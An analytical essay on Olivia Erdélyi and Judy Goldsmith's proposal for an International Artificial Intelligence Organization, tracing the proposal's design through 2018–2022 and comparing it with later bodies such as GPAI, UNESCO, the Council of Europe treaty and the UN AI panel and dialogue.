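# Olivia J. Erdélyi's proposal for a global AI regulatory agency

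## Why Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted international rules for AI

In 2018 Olivia J. Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, proposed the International Artificial Intelligence Organization (IAIO), a new organization of governments to deal with AI. It would start as a place for discussion and for writing non-binding standards, and it might do more regulating later if enough countries wanted that. Nobody has set it up. They made the proposal in a short conference paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. About half of the paper deals with how international law comes into being, and their case for having international rules on AI at all rests largely on that half.

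Erdélyi came to AI from finance. She had worked on corporate law and financial regulation for the European Commission, the EU's Court of Justice and international law firms, according to The New Institute's profile, *Olivia J. Erdélyi*. Her affiliation was the University of Siegen in Germany on the 2018 paper and the University of Canterbury in New Zealand on a 2020 version. She has also been a visiting professor at Bonn and a consultant to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. A later profile, IPIE's *Olivia Erdelyi*, lists her as a lead auditor at the company SGS. Her financial background shows in the proposal, which takes many of its models of cooperation from banking and trade and cites the turmoil in financial markets as a warning about unprepared regulators.

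The paper describes AI policy as it stood in 2017. Canada, China, Japan, Britain, the United States and the EU had launched AI strategies, mainly to keep their economies competitive. AI researchers were calling for rules. The first disputes involving AI had reached the courts, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought some of the decisions were technically ignorant. In a revised version under the same title, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) recalled that there had been "virtually no discussion" of how to design institutions, let alone among governments.

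### Hard law, soft law and the bodies that make them

"International rules" can mean a treaty backed by a court or a list of recommendations. Erdélyi and Goldsmith distinguish hard law from soft law using a definition from the international relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, based on how precise a rule is, how far it is legally binding, and whether it delegates interpretation and implementation to a third party. Hard law is binding, is precise (or a court or regulator can make it so), and has a third party to interpret and enforce it. Soft law is weaker on at least one of these counts.

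TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, is hard law. In *Transnational Legal Process and State Change* (2010), the legal scholar Gregory Shaffer describes its provisions as binding, relatively precise and subject to third-party dispute settlement. The forty recommendations on money laundering issued in 1990 by the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments created, are soft law. No state was legally required to follow them, but many acted as if they were, because the task force reviews countries and they wanted to stay in good standing. By 2003 two binding UN conventions had incorporated the recommendations. Soft law can therefore influence what states do, and it sometimes becomes hard law.

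Organizations similarly vary in formality. A formal intergovernmental organization, such as the World Trade Organization, rests on a binding agreement and has a defined membership and permanent organs. An informal one rests on a shared understanding, its members acknowledge each other as members, and it has little administrative structure of its own. Erdélyi and Goldsmith give the example of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which the central bank governors of ten nations created. They thought both kinds could have real influence on international law, and they wanted the IAIO to start as an informal organization.

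### From spillovers to shared rules

The argument for international rules begins with externalities, which here are the effects of a country's AI policy on others. Erdélyi and Goldsmith reason that when countries regulate separately, their approaches differ and create conflicts for people subject to more than one regime. Those people come to see the problem as larger than any one country and national law as unsuited to solving it, which creates pressure for international rules. The 2020 version adds that governments have limited ability and willingness to control the effects of their policies abroad. Erdélyi and Goldsmith therefore want the scope of coordination to match the reach of the externalities, which they call the only way to control them effectively.

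Erdélyi and Goldsmith also wanted countries to coordinate early, because coordination is easier before governments have committed to their own policies. A government that has already committed to a policy may struggle to withdraw it without political damage.

This chain is plausible, but it combines two kinds of spillover. Friction arises when two countries each write a sensible rule and no company can obey both. Harm arises when lax rules in one country allow something that hurts people in another. Countries may be able to resolve friction just by agreeing to accept each other's tests. Preventing harm requires a minimum standard that the lax country would rather not have, which is much harder to negotiate. The explicit reasoning in the 2018 version is mostly about friction, while the worries that make it urgent, such as autonomous weapons, are mostly about harm. The clearest example of harmful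 spillover appears in the 2020 version, where Erdélyi and Goldsmith describe an "AI race" in which countries and developers cut corners on safety to get ahead. They list the race among AI's dangers but don't build it into their argument. They don't work through a case of one country's AI law damaging another country in either version, so the existence of such cases remains an assumption, though a fair one.

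### How international rules take hold

Writing a common rule is easier than getting people to follow it. Erdélyi and Goldsmith distinguish rules that have authority, because people accept them as legitimate and institutions absorb them, from symbolic rules that change nobody's behavior. Shaffer defines this legitimacy as the belief that one ought to obey a rule or institution. He breaks it down into who took part in making the rule, whether the procedure was fair, and whether the result works.

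The underlying theory comes from *Transnational Legal Orders* (2015), which Shaffer wrote and edited with the sociologist Terence Halliday. A transnational legal order is a set of legal norms, with the organizations and people behind them, that shapes how people understand and practice law across countries. Such orders develop in cycles. A national model, most often American or European, becomes an international norm, which other countries enact. Officials, judges or businesses in those countries then resist it or adapt it to their own purposes. When these problems reach the international body behind the norm, it revises the norm, and the process may eventually settle.

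A transnational legal order can also become unsettled. Shaffer and Halliday (2021), in *International Law and Transnational Legal Orders*, give the World Trade Organization as an example. The United States was central in creating that order and did the most to shape its norms. Brazil, India and China adapted their laws and professions to those norms, became good at trade law, and won challenges to American practices. Their success helped turn the United States against the order.

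Erdélyi and Goldsmith take three causes of failure from this theory. Parties may fight over what the problem is, since each diagnosis favors somebody. People with power at home who were absent from the international talks, or who lost there, may block the result, a problem called "actor mismatch". Or the negotiators may have reached agreement by using vague wording, which each country then interprets in its own way.

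Pressure from stronger states doesn't solve these problems. During the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, international lenders made Indonesia rewrite its bankruptcy law and set up a commercial court, but Shaffer recounts that the reforms often had no effect in practice. The UN's trade law commission had less power to compel states, but it had more influence on bankruptcy law because national officials took home models they had helped draft.

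Erdélyi and Goldsmith conclude from this kind of evidence that coercion "irrevocably destroys" a norm's legitimacy. Their source, Shaffer, makes a weaker claim. He writes only that coercive measures "can de-legitimate" a legal process by causing resentment, and he quotes the political scientist Ian Hurd, who says that many structures people now accept as legitimate began in coercion. If Hurd is right, the damage is not always irrevocable. The weaker claim is still enough for Erdélyi and Goldsmith's purpose, because a country that adopts AI rules only under pressure will probably not put much effort into enforcing them.

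In their account, the most important factor is how well a norm fits the receiving country's institutions, culture and existing plans for reform. For example, Brazil's government was already worried about organized crime and corruption and found the money-laundering recommendations useful. It made money laundering a crime, created a financial intelligence unit and required banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Argentina acted largely because of outside pressure, with little demand at home, and Shaffer reports that the recommendations had less effect there in practice.

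Rules that fit local conditions have a drawback that Erdélyi and Goldsmith don't mention. The anthropologist Sally Merry, whom Shaffer quotes, found that human rights norms spread more easily when they leave local hierarchies alone, but bring about more change when they challenge them. Similarly, an AI standard that every government can adopt comfortably may require very little of any of them.

The evidence is also limited. Shaffer draws on five comparative studies, covering bankruptcy, patents and competition, money laundering, water services and primary schooling. They explain well why similar rules end up differently in different places, but they reveal less about how long the process takes. The money-laundering norms took about thirteen years to go from recommendations to binding conventions, while Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted their organization "with all deliberate haste". That demand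 fits awkwardly with a theory in which rules take hold only after several rounds of resistance and revision.

### One cycle, with an invented example

In a hypothetical case, Country A requires vendors of software that screens job applications to test it for ethnic bias before they sell it. The test needs data on applicants' ethnicity, which Country B forbids employers to collect. A vendor can't serve both markets with one product, so A's law causes trouble for companies that had no say in it. Governments then open talks on a common standard.

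In the first round, A's delegates treat the subject as discrimination, B's as privacy, and those of Country C, a big software exporter, as a trade barrier. Digital ministries and large vendors negotiate without the labor inspectors who will have to check on employers. To finish on time, everyone agrees that vendors shall carry out "appropriate testing for unfair outcomes". A takes this to mean its old test. B takes it to mean a signed declaration from the vendor, which B's labor inspectors ignore. Country D signs because A has threatened to withdraw its trade preferences, copies the text into law and never inspects anyone. The vendor faces the same conflicting demands as before, although both now comply with an international standard.

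The governments bring the inspectors to the second round. One of them, whom both sides trust, has also worked for the international body (the theory calls such people intermediaries). She suggests a method her colleagues already use on employers, which is to submit pairs of made-up applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the results. This needs no data about real applicants, so A gets a proper test and B keeps its privacy law. Both have staff who know how to run the test. The new text spells out the procedure. D ignores it for a few years, then adopts it willingly after a hiring scandal of its own. The rule has settled, at least until employers replace the screening software with automated interviews, which paired applications can't test.

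### Do spillovers call for a single agency?

The argument from externalities counts against every country going its own way, but it doesn't show which alternative is best. Even if AI policy spills across borders badly enough to need coordination, countries could recognize each other's tests, sign a treaty without founding an organization to run it, let their regulators meet as a network, or divide the field among several bodies.

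Erdélyi and Goldsmith supply counterexamples themselves. To show that formal and informal bodies can work side by side, they praise the cooperation between the International Monetary Fund and the various G-groups of governments in financial regulation, and between the Australia Group, an informal body, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a formal one. But financial crises and chemical weapons are among the most serious cross-border problems, and by their account more than one organization manages each of them well.

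The 2020 principle that coordination should reach as far as AI's effects also suggests that different uses of AI need different groups of countries. Software that helps one country's judges with sentencing has little effect on neighboring countries, while autonomous weapons concern everyone. Erdélyi and Goldsmith worry about both. A single agency could handle them through separate committees, but the principle doesn't require one agency to do so.

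The argument would be complete with the added premise that several bodies would get in each other's way. Erdélyi and Goldsmith offer some support for this premise by noting that overlapping and conflicting legal orders make the law less coherent. In 2020 they added that a framework built around one agency would reduce duplication and competition and divide the work better. But they don't compare fields that have a single lead body with fields that have several, and the claim needs that evidence.

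Some of Shaffer's cases suggest that overlap can be useful. In South Africa, activists used human rights and competition norms to challenge patent protection under TRIPS, which helped them push back somewhat against high drug prices. The more striking case is primary school fees, which international financial institutions had encouraged poor countries to charge. By 2000, 77 of the 79 countries in a World Bank study had some kind of fee. Under UN human rights treaties, which had much weaker institutions behind them, primary education was supposed to be free. The human rights position still prevailed when the World Bank dropped its support for fees, and by 2006 the Bank had a reputation as the leading global advocate of public spending on education.

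If a single organization had been in charge of education policy, and it had been the one that favored fees, the correction would have had to come from inside. The same would be true of an AI agency that got an early question wrong, and early mistakes are likely because nobody can yet foresee the field's problems, as Erdélyi and Goldsmith themselves insist. But having several organizations also causes problems, since small countries can't staff half a dozen parallel negotiations and companies can choose whichever forum is most lenient. How much duplication matters also depends on how many bodies are already at work. In 2017 there was almost nothing to duplicate, but by 2020 there were several candidates, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith accepted that one of them might do the job instead of a new agency.

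## The 2018 design: an informal body that could gain powers later

Erdélyi and Goldsmith more or less assumed the case for a single body and focused mostly on how formal it should be. The IAIO would start by issuing non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards to help national officials write their own AI rules, ideally before each government had a policy of its own to defend.

Regulators lacked the expertise to do this alone, so the IAIO would bring in people from industry and universities as well as the public sector. Specialists in AI, law, politics and ethics would join the first talks about how to set up the organization and what it should work on, and regular large consultations would follow. In 2020 Erdélyi and Goldsmith added that a neutral country should host it, to limit political conflict. They describe little else about the organization and otherwise argue for starting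 informally.

### The six trade-offs

Erdélyi and Goldsmith draw on political science for their argument. In *Organization without delegation*, Vabulas and Snidal (2013) argue that states use informal organizations when they want flexibility, sovereignty, control of information, speed, little bureaucracy, or a way to manage uncertainty in a crisis. Erdélyi and Goldsmith turn these reasons into six trade-offs, each with a harder and a softer side, and ask which side suits AI.

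Erdélyi and Goldsmith first weigh binding commitments against flexibility. States tend to bind themselves when they broadly agree, when cheating is hard to spot, or when they want to show that they are serious. They think AI partly fits these conditions. No country can escape its effects, so most will probably want to cooperate sincerely, and spotting violations will take technical skill that weaker countries lack. But states have no broad agreement to build on. AI is so new that nobody can foresee its problems, and very different countries would be arguing over questions that keep changing.

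Delegation means letting a central body make decisions for its members. States resist this most in matters of national security, which include military AI and some data mining, so they would keep their autonomy there at first. In the long run, Erdélyi and Goldsmith expect strong collective oversight to be necessary, because AI will shift power between countries and tempt them to cheat. This is hard to reconcile with the sincere cooperation they predicted a paragraph earlier, though some countries may be sincere and others tempted. Soft rules could be enough permanently if most countries are sincere, but if the leading AI powers are tempted to cheat, those rules will fail for the uses of AI that worry Erdélyi and Goldsmith most.

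The IAIO would have to balance pooling members' information against letting each state control what it shares. Governments have usually been cautious about sharing information on technologies this important, so states would keep close control at first. A later treaty on some use of AI would require them to disclose more, so that members could check compliance.

An informal body also takes fewer resources to set up than a formal one, though a formal body takes fewer to run because recurring matters follow set procedures. Erdélyi and Goldsmith prioritized an easy start because unregulated AI applications were already spreading and a quick consensus was unlikely. They think "less is probably more" in administration while the founders settle the organization's purpose and membership. Informality also suited AI in 2018 because the field was still mostly unknown, and informal bodies are good at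 handling the unknown, while formal ones are good at routine work.

| Trade-off | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment or flexibility | Flexible cooperation while countries look for common ground | Possibly a more binding framework |
| Delegation or state autonomy | States keep their decision-making power | Strong collective oversight and enforcement |
| Collective or close control of information | Each state controls what it shares | More disclosure, to check compliance with treaties |
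| Low long-term or low initial costs | Quick, cheap agreements | Standard procedures, given expertise and consensus |
| Complex or minimal administration | Minimal | A larger bureaucracy for oversight, disputes and enforcement |
| Routine or uncertainty management | Room to cope with uncertainty | Formal arrangements built on shared ideas |

The proposal starts with the softer option in all six trade-offs, mostly for the same two reasons. Nobody knew enough about AI, and governments didn't agree.

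### Second best on purpose

Erdélyi and Goldsmith find it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a highly institutionalized organization with binding powers to make law, settle disputes and enforce its decisions would do better than an informal one. They set the idea aside because international support for such a body is "off the table" until countries are clearer about its purpose, its members, the issues it would regulate and the direction it would take.

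Erdélyi and Goldsmith write that states can safely skip delegation when an agreement enforces itself because everyone gains more from cooperating than from cheating, or when one country's actions barely affect others. AI as they describe it meets neither condition. Their case for starting with an informal body therefore rests almost entirely on what governments would accept in 2018, rather than on how well such a body would do the job.

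That is a respectable reason, but it raises the standard for the historical precedents. Erdélyi and Goldsmith expect to need a formal body eventually, so they need examples of informal bodies that gained binding powers soon enough, not just examples of successful informal bodies. The 2018 version also contains the line "We must get it right the first time", which is hard to reconcile with a design meant to be tried out and revised.

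### What the precedents show

Erdélyi and Goldsmith cite the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 trade deal that eventually became the World Trade Organization (WTO), as an informal arrangement that turned formal. According to McRae's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (2021), GATT had no real institutional structure and relied on an interim secretariat meant for a different body. But its members had binding obligations from the start, including limits on the tariffs they could charge, and together they could authorize an injured member to retaliate.

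GATT combined hard law with a soft organization, while the IAIO would begin with soft law and a soft organization. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's scheme obscures this difference because it puts hard law and formal organization on the same side of every trade-off, though one often exists without the other. In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Abbott, Keohane and colleagues give the example of the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. A similarly narrow treaty on a single use of AI, with hardly any organization attached, is a possible starting point that Erdélyi and Goldsmith don't consider.

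GATT's origins are good evidence for starting small, for a reason the 2018 paper doesn't mention. More than 50 countries had negotiated a charter for a much more ambitious International Trade Organization, with rules on employment, investment and services. The US Congress opposed it, and in 1950 the American government gave up on ratification, according to the WTO's *The GATT years*. That left GATT, a stopgap that 23 countries had signed. It stayed "provisional" for 47 years, and a similar delay would give the IAIO its binding powers in about 2065. GATT's provisional status ended only after governments had found ways around low tariffs, trade in services had grown up outside the rules, and the system for settling disputes was causing concern.

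Erdélyi and Goldsmith's precedent for staying informal is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Its decisions have no legal force, yet many countries apply its standards, including countries outside it, according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance of Banking*. *International organizations*, a page by Poland's financial regulator, KNF, puts the committee's membership at 45 central banks and supervisory authorities from 28 jurisdictions. Much of the committee's success probably comes from its members' ability to apply a standard to banks they already supervise. Hardly any country had an AI regulator in 2018, so the IAIO's delegates would have had to persuade others at home to apply its standards. Bank supervisors are also a fairly uniform group, whereas Erdélyi and Goldsmith expected the IAIO's members to be "very heterogeneous".

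Their third example is the Australia Group, whose participants coordinate measures such as export controls to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. It had 15 participants in 1985, and the WTO later counted 43. Participants take on no legally binding obligations, as the Australia Group explains. According to the group's *Relationship with the CWC and the BWC*, participants backed the negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed it when it opened for signature in January 1993, and are active in the organization that runs it.

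The informal group came first and stayed informal, while the binding powers arrived through a separate treaty with its own organization. Money-laundering rules developed similarly. UN conventions made some similar duties binding, while the task force behind the original recommendations remained informal. An IAIO that followed this path would do useful work drafting rules for a treaty conference elsewhere to adopt, but Erdélyi and Goldsmith had in mind an agency whose own powers would grow. The arrangement can also cause resentment. The Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* reports that countries in the Non-Aligned Movement object to the group because they have already made binding promises under the weapons treaties, and see its controls as contrary to the technical exchange that the biological weapons treaty promised them.

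An earlier draft by Vabulas and Snidal (2011), *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, lists 29 informal bodies, and it shows only two, GATT and a forum of gas-exporting countries, becoming formal. The true share is probably higher, because they built the list partly from organizations missing from a database of formal ones, so a body that had formalized early could have been left out. In examples from Abbott and colleagues, the rules on ozone-depleting chemicals hardened within two years, the level of legalization in whaling stayed about the same, and exchange-rate rules softened when fixed rates gave way to floating ones. But the ozone rules, the fastest success, began with a binding treaty.

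### Gaps in the design

An informal IAIO wouldn't meet Erdélyi and Goldsmith's own definition of an intergovernmental organization, which is a formal entity that rests on an agreement under international law, has at least three members (sometimes two), and has at least one organ with a will distinct from that of its members. The informal version would lack the agreement and probably the organ. They immediately go on to describe informal organizations as a type of intergovernmental organization, so the inconsistency is partly careless drafting. Vabulas and Snidal avoid the problem by defining the informal kind separately, with regular meetings but no independent secretariat.

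The missing organ matters in practice, though, because in most organizations it means a staff that can prepare an agenda, publish an unwelcome report or run the kind of large consultation Erdélyi and Goldsmith want. The IAIO could borrow a staff, but they would also answer to whoever lent them. GATT borrowed its staff, and the Alliance of Small Island States works out of the UN offices of whichever country chairs it.

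Industry's role is just as unclear. Vabulas and Snidal require states to play the main part in an informal intergovernmental organization, with companies and campaign groups at most on the margins. Erdélyi and Goldsmith first describe an IAIO that unites governments, industry and academics, which suggests membership, but later write of consulting them. Companies held much of the expertise that the IAIO would need, so whether they were members or advisers would affect who really wrote the standards.

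Erdélyi and Goldsmith also don't specify what would trigger the move to binding powers. They mention sufficient international support, more expertise and a clearer idea of what to regulate, but they don't give a test or a date, or say who would decide. The soft phase is supposed to produce the consensus that binding powers require, so if no consensus forms, the soft phase just continues. By their own reasoning, waiting is a problem, since governments would meanwhile adopt policies that they would later find hard to abandon. The founders could set a trigger, for example by requiring the organization to call a treaty conference on a guideline once two thirds of the members had put it into national law.

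The gap on verification is more serious. Erdélyi and Goldsmith expect violations to be tempting and hard to detect, but they would let each state control its own information at the start. The organization might then never find out whether anyone follows its guidelines, and it would need that evidence to argue for stronger ones. Compliance with soft law can be checked, as the money-laundering task force does when it reviews countries against recommendations that are not legally binding.

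Erdélyi and Goldsmith don't discuss voting, funding, or whether the IAIO should admit every state or begin with the few that build advanced AI. GATT gave each member one vote but in practice decided by consensus. Consensus in the IAIO would let a leading AI country block any standard, while majority voting would let countries with no AI industry outvote that country, which might then leave. They left the details to future research, which is reasonable in a short conference paper, but whether the IAIO could ever become the regulator they wanted depends on several of these details.

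### One central body or several

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp address a question that Erdélyi and Goldsmith had mostly left aside, and they cite the IAIO proposal as one of the calls for a central body. They define centralization as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. They examine how centralized and fragmented arrangements have worked in trade, the environment and other fields, but don't assess any particular blueprint.

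The main attraction of a central body is power. Countries have kept trade measures out of environmental treaties for fear of clashing with the WTO. No comparable authority resolves conflicts between the environmental treaties themselves, and for years the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Starting the IAIO as an informal body gives up most of this advantage. Other organizations worry about the WTO because its rules are binding, and few would redraft a treaty to avoid contradicting an IAIO guideline.

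Centralization also saves money and makes it easier to take part. Small countries and civil society groups would have fewer meetings to attend, and fewer organizations would be competing for scarce machine-learning experts. The IAIO could offer these benefits from its first day, but only if other forums did less, and it would have no authority to make them do so.

Against this, central institutions are slow to negotiate. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to get 125 parties to a 38% cut. An informal IAIO would avoid the delay at its founding but might only postpone it. The plan is to gather a wide membership first and negotiate binding powers afterward, which looks more like 1986 than 1947. (The later round also covered far more subjects, so the number of parties explains only part of the difference.)

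Central institutions can also be brittle. Companies find one organization easier to lobby than ten, and an old institution may not adapt. The International Labour Organization, for example, struggled to reform itself in the 1990s. Informality makes adapting easier because guidelines are easier to revise than treaties, but it does little to prevent lobbying in an organization that invites industry to take part and has few staff. Cihon and colleagues suggest periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses to keep institutions adaptable, and either would have given the IAIO the timetable it lacks. They also warn that an ineffective institution that survives can block better ones. An IAIO that never moved beyond guidelines would fit that description, and some governments might prefer that, since Vabulas and Snidal point out that states sometimes use informal organizations to prevent formal ones.

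The proposal also involves a choice between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement removed most legal obligations so that the United States could join, but it later withdrew. The IAIO would start with wide membership and leave strict rules for later. But the countries that lead in AI are also among the most likely to resist binding rules, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith don't explain why some years of discussion would lead them to accept such rules.

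Cihon and colleagues are undecided about forum shopping, where states pick whichever organization suits them. Rich countries moved intellectual property from one UN body to another and finally to the WTO, despite protests from poorer countries. Yet campaigners got a treaty against landmines by leaving a forum that had stalled. Governments also take issues to powerless forums to placate voters, and the early IAIO could easily be used that way. Cihon and colleagues are also undecided about policy coordination. A central body can prevent contradictory rules, but separate bodies sometimes come together without one, as various trade treaties did over several decades before the WTO.

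They conclude that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of issues could do good, while locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". The IAIO does fairly well at avoiding lock-in because an informal body is easier to change. It does not answer their bluntest objection, that the obstacle may be geopolitics rather than the number of institutions. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO had American support, which may fully explain their strength. States with a technological lead in autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare have mostly opposed binding limits on them, and a new organization would not change their reasons for doing so.

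Cihon and colleagues expected AI governance to stay fragmented for the time being. They advised monitoring whether the existing bodies contradicted each other, worked together and filled the gaps between them. AI governance has remained fragmented. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that many people had come to expect several overlapping institutions. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting whose participants were still asking for deliberate mapping and coordination.

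## From a new agency to an existing one, 2019 to 2026

By about 2019, Erdélyi's proposal no longer required a new organization. In *The case for a global AI framework*, an essay for the Brussels think tank Friends of Europe, she allowed either a new or an existing intergovernmental organization to run the international rules. The essay probably dates from the second half of 2019, because it mentions the G20's AI principles of June 2019 and describes the OECD's AI observatory, which opened in February 2020, as soon to be launched.

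She also moved international talks from the start of the process, where the 2018 design had put them, to a later stage. In the essay, each country first builds a framework that suits its own interests and institutions, and these frameworks become the basis of the international one. This order fits the evidence that rules take hold when they suit local conditions, but it gives up some of the advantage of an early start.

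Erdélyi then asks, without answering, whether it is still "appropriate or tenable" for states to invoke sovereignty to justify unilateral decisions with global effects. The question matters because the 2018 design is based on the premise that states won't yet give up sovereignty. If sovereignty can't justify harming other countries, then states owe each other coordination. But almost any AI policy in a large country affects others, so the principle needs a threshold. A government that lets its companies export autonomous weapons has a weaker claim to be left alone than one that subsidizes translation software. Somebody would have to decide which effects count, and states are reluctant to delegate that kind of decision.

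### Four candidates

In the May 2020 version, Erdélyi and Goldsmith saw "a rudimentary institutional structure" where there had been none. They now thought it counterproductive to add another institution if an existing one could do the IAIO's job, and they found four that might be able to. Their abstract still proposes a framework organized around a new agency, so the revision was incomplete.

They considered the OECD's AI Policy Observatory the strongest candidate. It collects evidence on AI policy and brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. It was informal enough for the early stage, and it could draw on the OECD's formal structures if governments later wanted something stronger. The OECD had also adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in 2019. But to lead global policy, the Observatory would have to represent the whole international community,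 not only OECD countries.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, didn't have that problem. It had begun a two-year project in November 2019 to write a global standard on AI ethics. The project was narrower than the OECD's work, but Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought UNESCO could broaden it.

The Global Governance of AI Roundtable had met in Dubai in 2018 and 2019. It had political appeal because a forum outside the West might bring in countries that distrusted the usual hosts. It also had no entrenched practices to change. The Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada had announced in 2018, was still hard to judge because its structure and mandate were unclear.

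Erdélyi and Goldsmith ruled out the World Economic Forum as the lead body because it is a private organization that involves governments only indirectly, although its pilot projects influenced policy. They rejected the European Commission and the Council of Europe because they represent the EU, not the world. They noted that the G7 and G20 had wider agendas than AI, and considered them more useful as quick, flexible groups supporting formal organizations. They thought all of these bodies should still have some role.

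They don't apply these tests evenly. The OECD and UNESCO also have wider agendas than AI. The Dubai roundtable's main purpose was to help a United Arab Emirates minister write a national strategy, which is hardly more global than the European Commission's work. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization separate from the EU, and its members include Britain, Switzerland and Turkey.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith set three requirements for whichever body took the lead. It had to be an intergovernmental organization, so that governments would be involved enough to change their own policies and could add binding powers later. It had to include many disciplines and kinds of participants from the first talks onward. And its setup had to reflect both the interests of all relevant parties and "existing power constellations". The last requirement is difficult to meet because giving the leading AI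 powers influence that matches their strength will look unfair to most other countries, but ignoring that strength may drive the leading powers away.

### Regulation as joint work

The 2020 version also adds an argument about communication. Erdélyi and Goldsmith think that most people picture regulation as binding rules that the state imposes, and that businesses therefore treat the state as an enemy to work around. They argue that in modern practice, government, industry and civil society produce regulation together, because no single party has the knowledge or resources to do it alone. A company that takes part early can get its interests into the rules, and the government gets expertise it lacks.

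They use safety as an example of how interests that seem opposed may coincide. A developer can save money by cutting corners, but unsafe products destroy public trust and eventually the market, which leaves everyone worse off. This is true of the industry as a whole but much less true of a single company, which keeps all of the savings and shares the loss of trust with its competitors. A company can therefore understand the argument perfectly and still cut corners. Better communication won't fix that, but binding rules or liability might.

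Erdélyi and Goldsmith's description of the barriers between professions is more convincing. Businesses complain that governments are slow and know too little. Academics find that businesses and officials struggle with problems that published research has already solved. Officials have less money than the companies whose products they must assess. Researchers and policymakers also make recommendations without consulting technical experts, which can lead to rules that nobody can implement and leave the public wrongly believing it is protected. Erdélyi and Goldsmith report that enthusiasm had already fallen in some AI policy groups because so little of the work led to action. They advise governments to approach participants with a clear, achievable agenda and to explain what regulation involves.

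A journal published another version in October 2022. In its abstract, Erdélyi and Goldsmith add agency problems to the obstacles facing regulators. These problems arise when people who act for others, such as officials acting for the public, have interests of their own. Erdélyi and Goldsmith also offer "a simplified impact assessment" of options for designing the regulatory architecture, to make their recommendation easier to put into practice. In the new abstract, they propose an international governance framework and no longer mention a new agency.

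### What became of the candidates

Two of the four candidates have merged. The Global Partnership started work in June 2020 with fifteen founding members and a secretariat at the OECD. At a summit in New Delhi in July 2024, the OECD (2024) announced that the partnership and the OECD's own AI work would combine under the partnership's name. The OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024) sets out the plan to put the members of both on an equal footing and to reduce costs and duplication. Erdélyi and Goldsmith had wanted a lead body for much the same reasons, although nothing shows that their paper influenced the merger.

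The merged partnership resembles the early IAIO in several ways. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, it has 46 member countries plus the EU, a plenary that meets twice a year, and a community of more than 500 specialists from government, industry, universities and civil society. It also defines the role of companies, unions and campaign groups, which the 2018 design left vague. They join the plenary's discussions as observers but have no part in its decisions. However, business and civil society sit on the steering group that prepares proposals, so they can still influence the agenda.

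Membership is still the partnership's weak point. It now includes eight countries outside the OECD, among them India, Brazil and Singapore, with Malta and Saudi Arabia joining in February 2026. China and Russia aren't members, and Senegal is the only African one. An applicant must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show that it promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, nominate qualified experts and pay €20,000 a year. Every member must then agree to admit it. In a summary of a ministerial meeting, the OECD (2026) calls growth "on the basis of shared values" an important objective. Shared values make agreement easier, but a partnership that grows on this basis is unlikely ever to represent the entire international community.

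UNESCO finished its project on schedule in November 2021, when its 193 member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI that covers subjects from privacy to the environment. It then helped countries assess how ready they were to apply the recommendation. This was close to what the IAIO was supposed to do in its first years, and UNESCO's membership was nearly universal. But the United States was not a member in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. The Dubai roundtable did not grow into an intergovernmental agency.

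The Council of Europe, which Erdélyi and Goldsmith had mistakenly dismissed, went furthest toward hard law. In September 2024 it opened for signature a binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe had helped negotiate it, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. The treaty is binding but not very precise, because it gives each party a lot of choice in how it deals with private companies. Even so, governments were able to agree on an AI treaty within seven years of the original proposal, without creating a new agency.

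### The UN and Shanghai

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in 2025 that weren't on the 2020 list. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together once a year to discuss policy. The panel must present its findings at every dialogue.

The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on July 1. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's subjects, from the economy and security to human rights and child safety. The panel warned that by the time evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. Erdélyi and Goldsmith had similarly argued for starting before anyone fully understood the problems.

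The IAIO would have both given expert advice and negotiated policy, but the UN has split these jobs between a panel and a dialogue. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) explains that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Keeping the panel separate from the dialogue protects the science, but nobody on the panel has the job of turning its findings into standards.

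More than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states attended the first dialogue, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). It was the first forum on AI governance open to every state under a General Assembly mandate. The participants disagreed about what they were there to discuss. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law, while the joint statement by China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom. According to EJIL: Talk!, participants agreed most about access to the technology and little about where governments should deal with AI's risks to peace and security. A universal forum makes such disagreements more visible but doesn't resolve them. Erdélyi and Goldsmith had listed disputes over the nature of the problem among the causes of failure.

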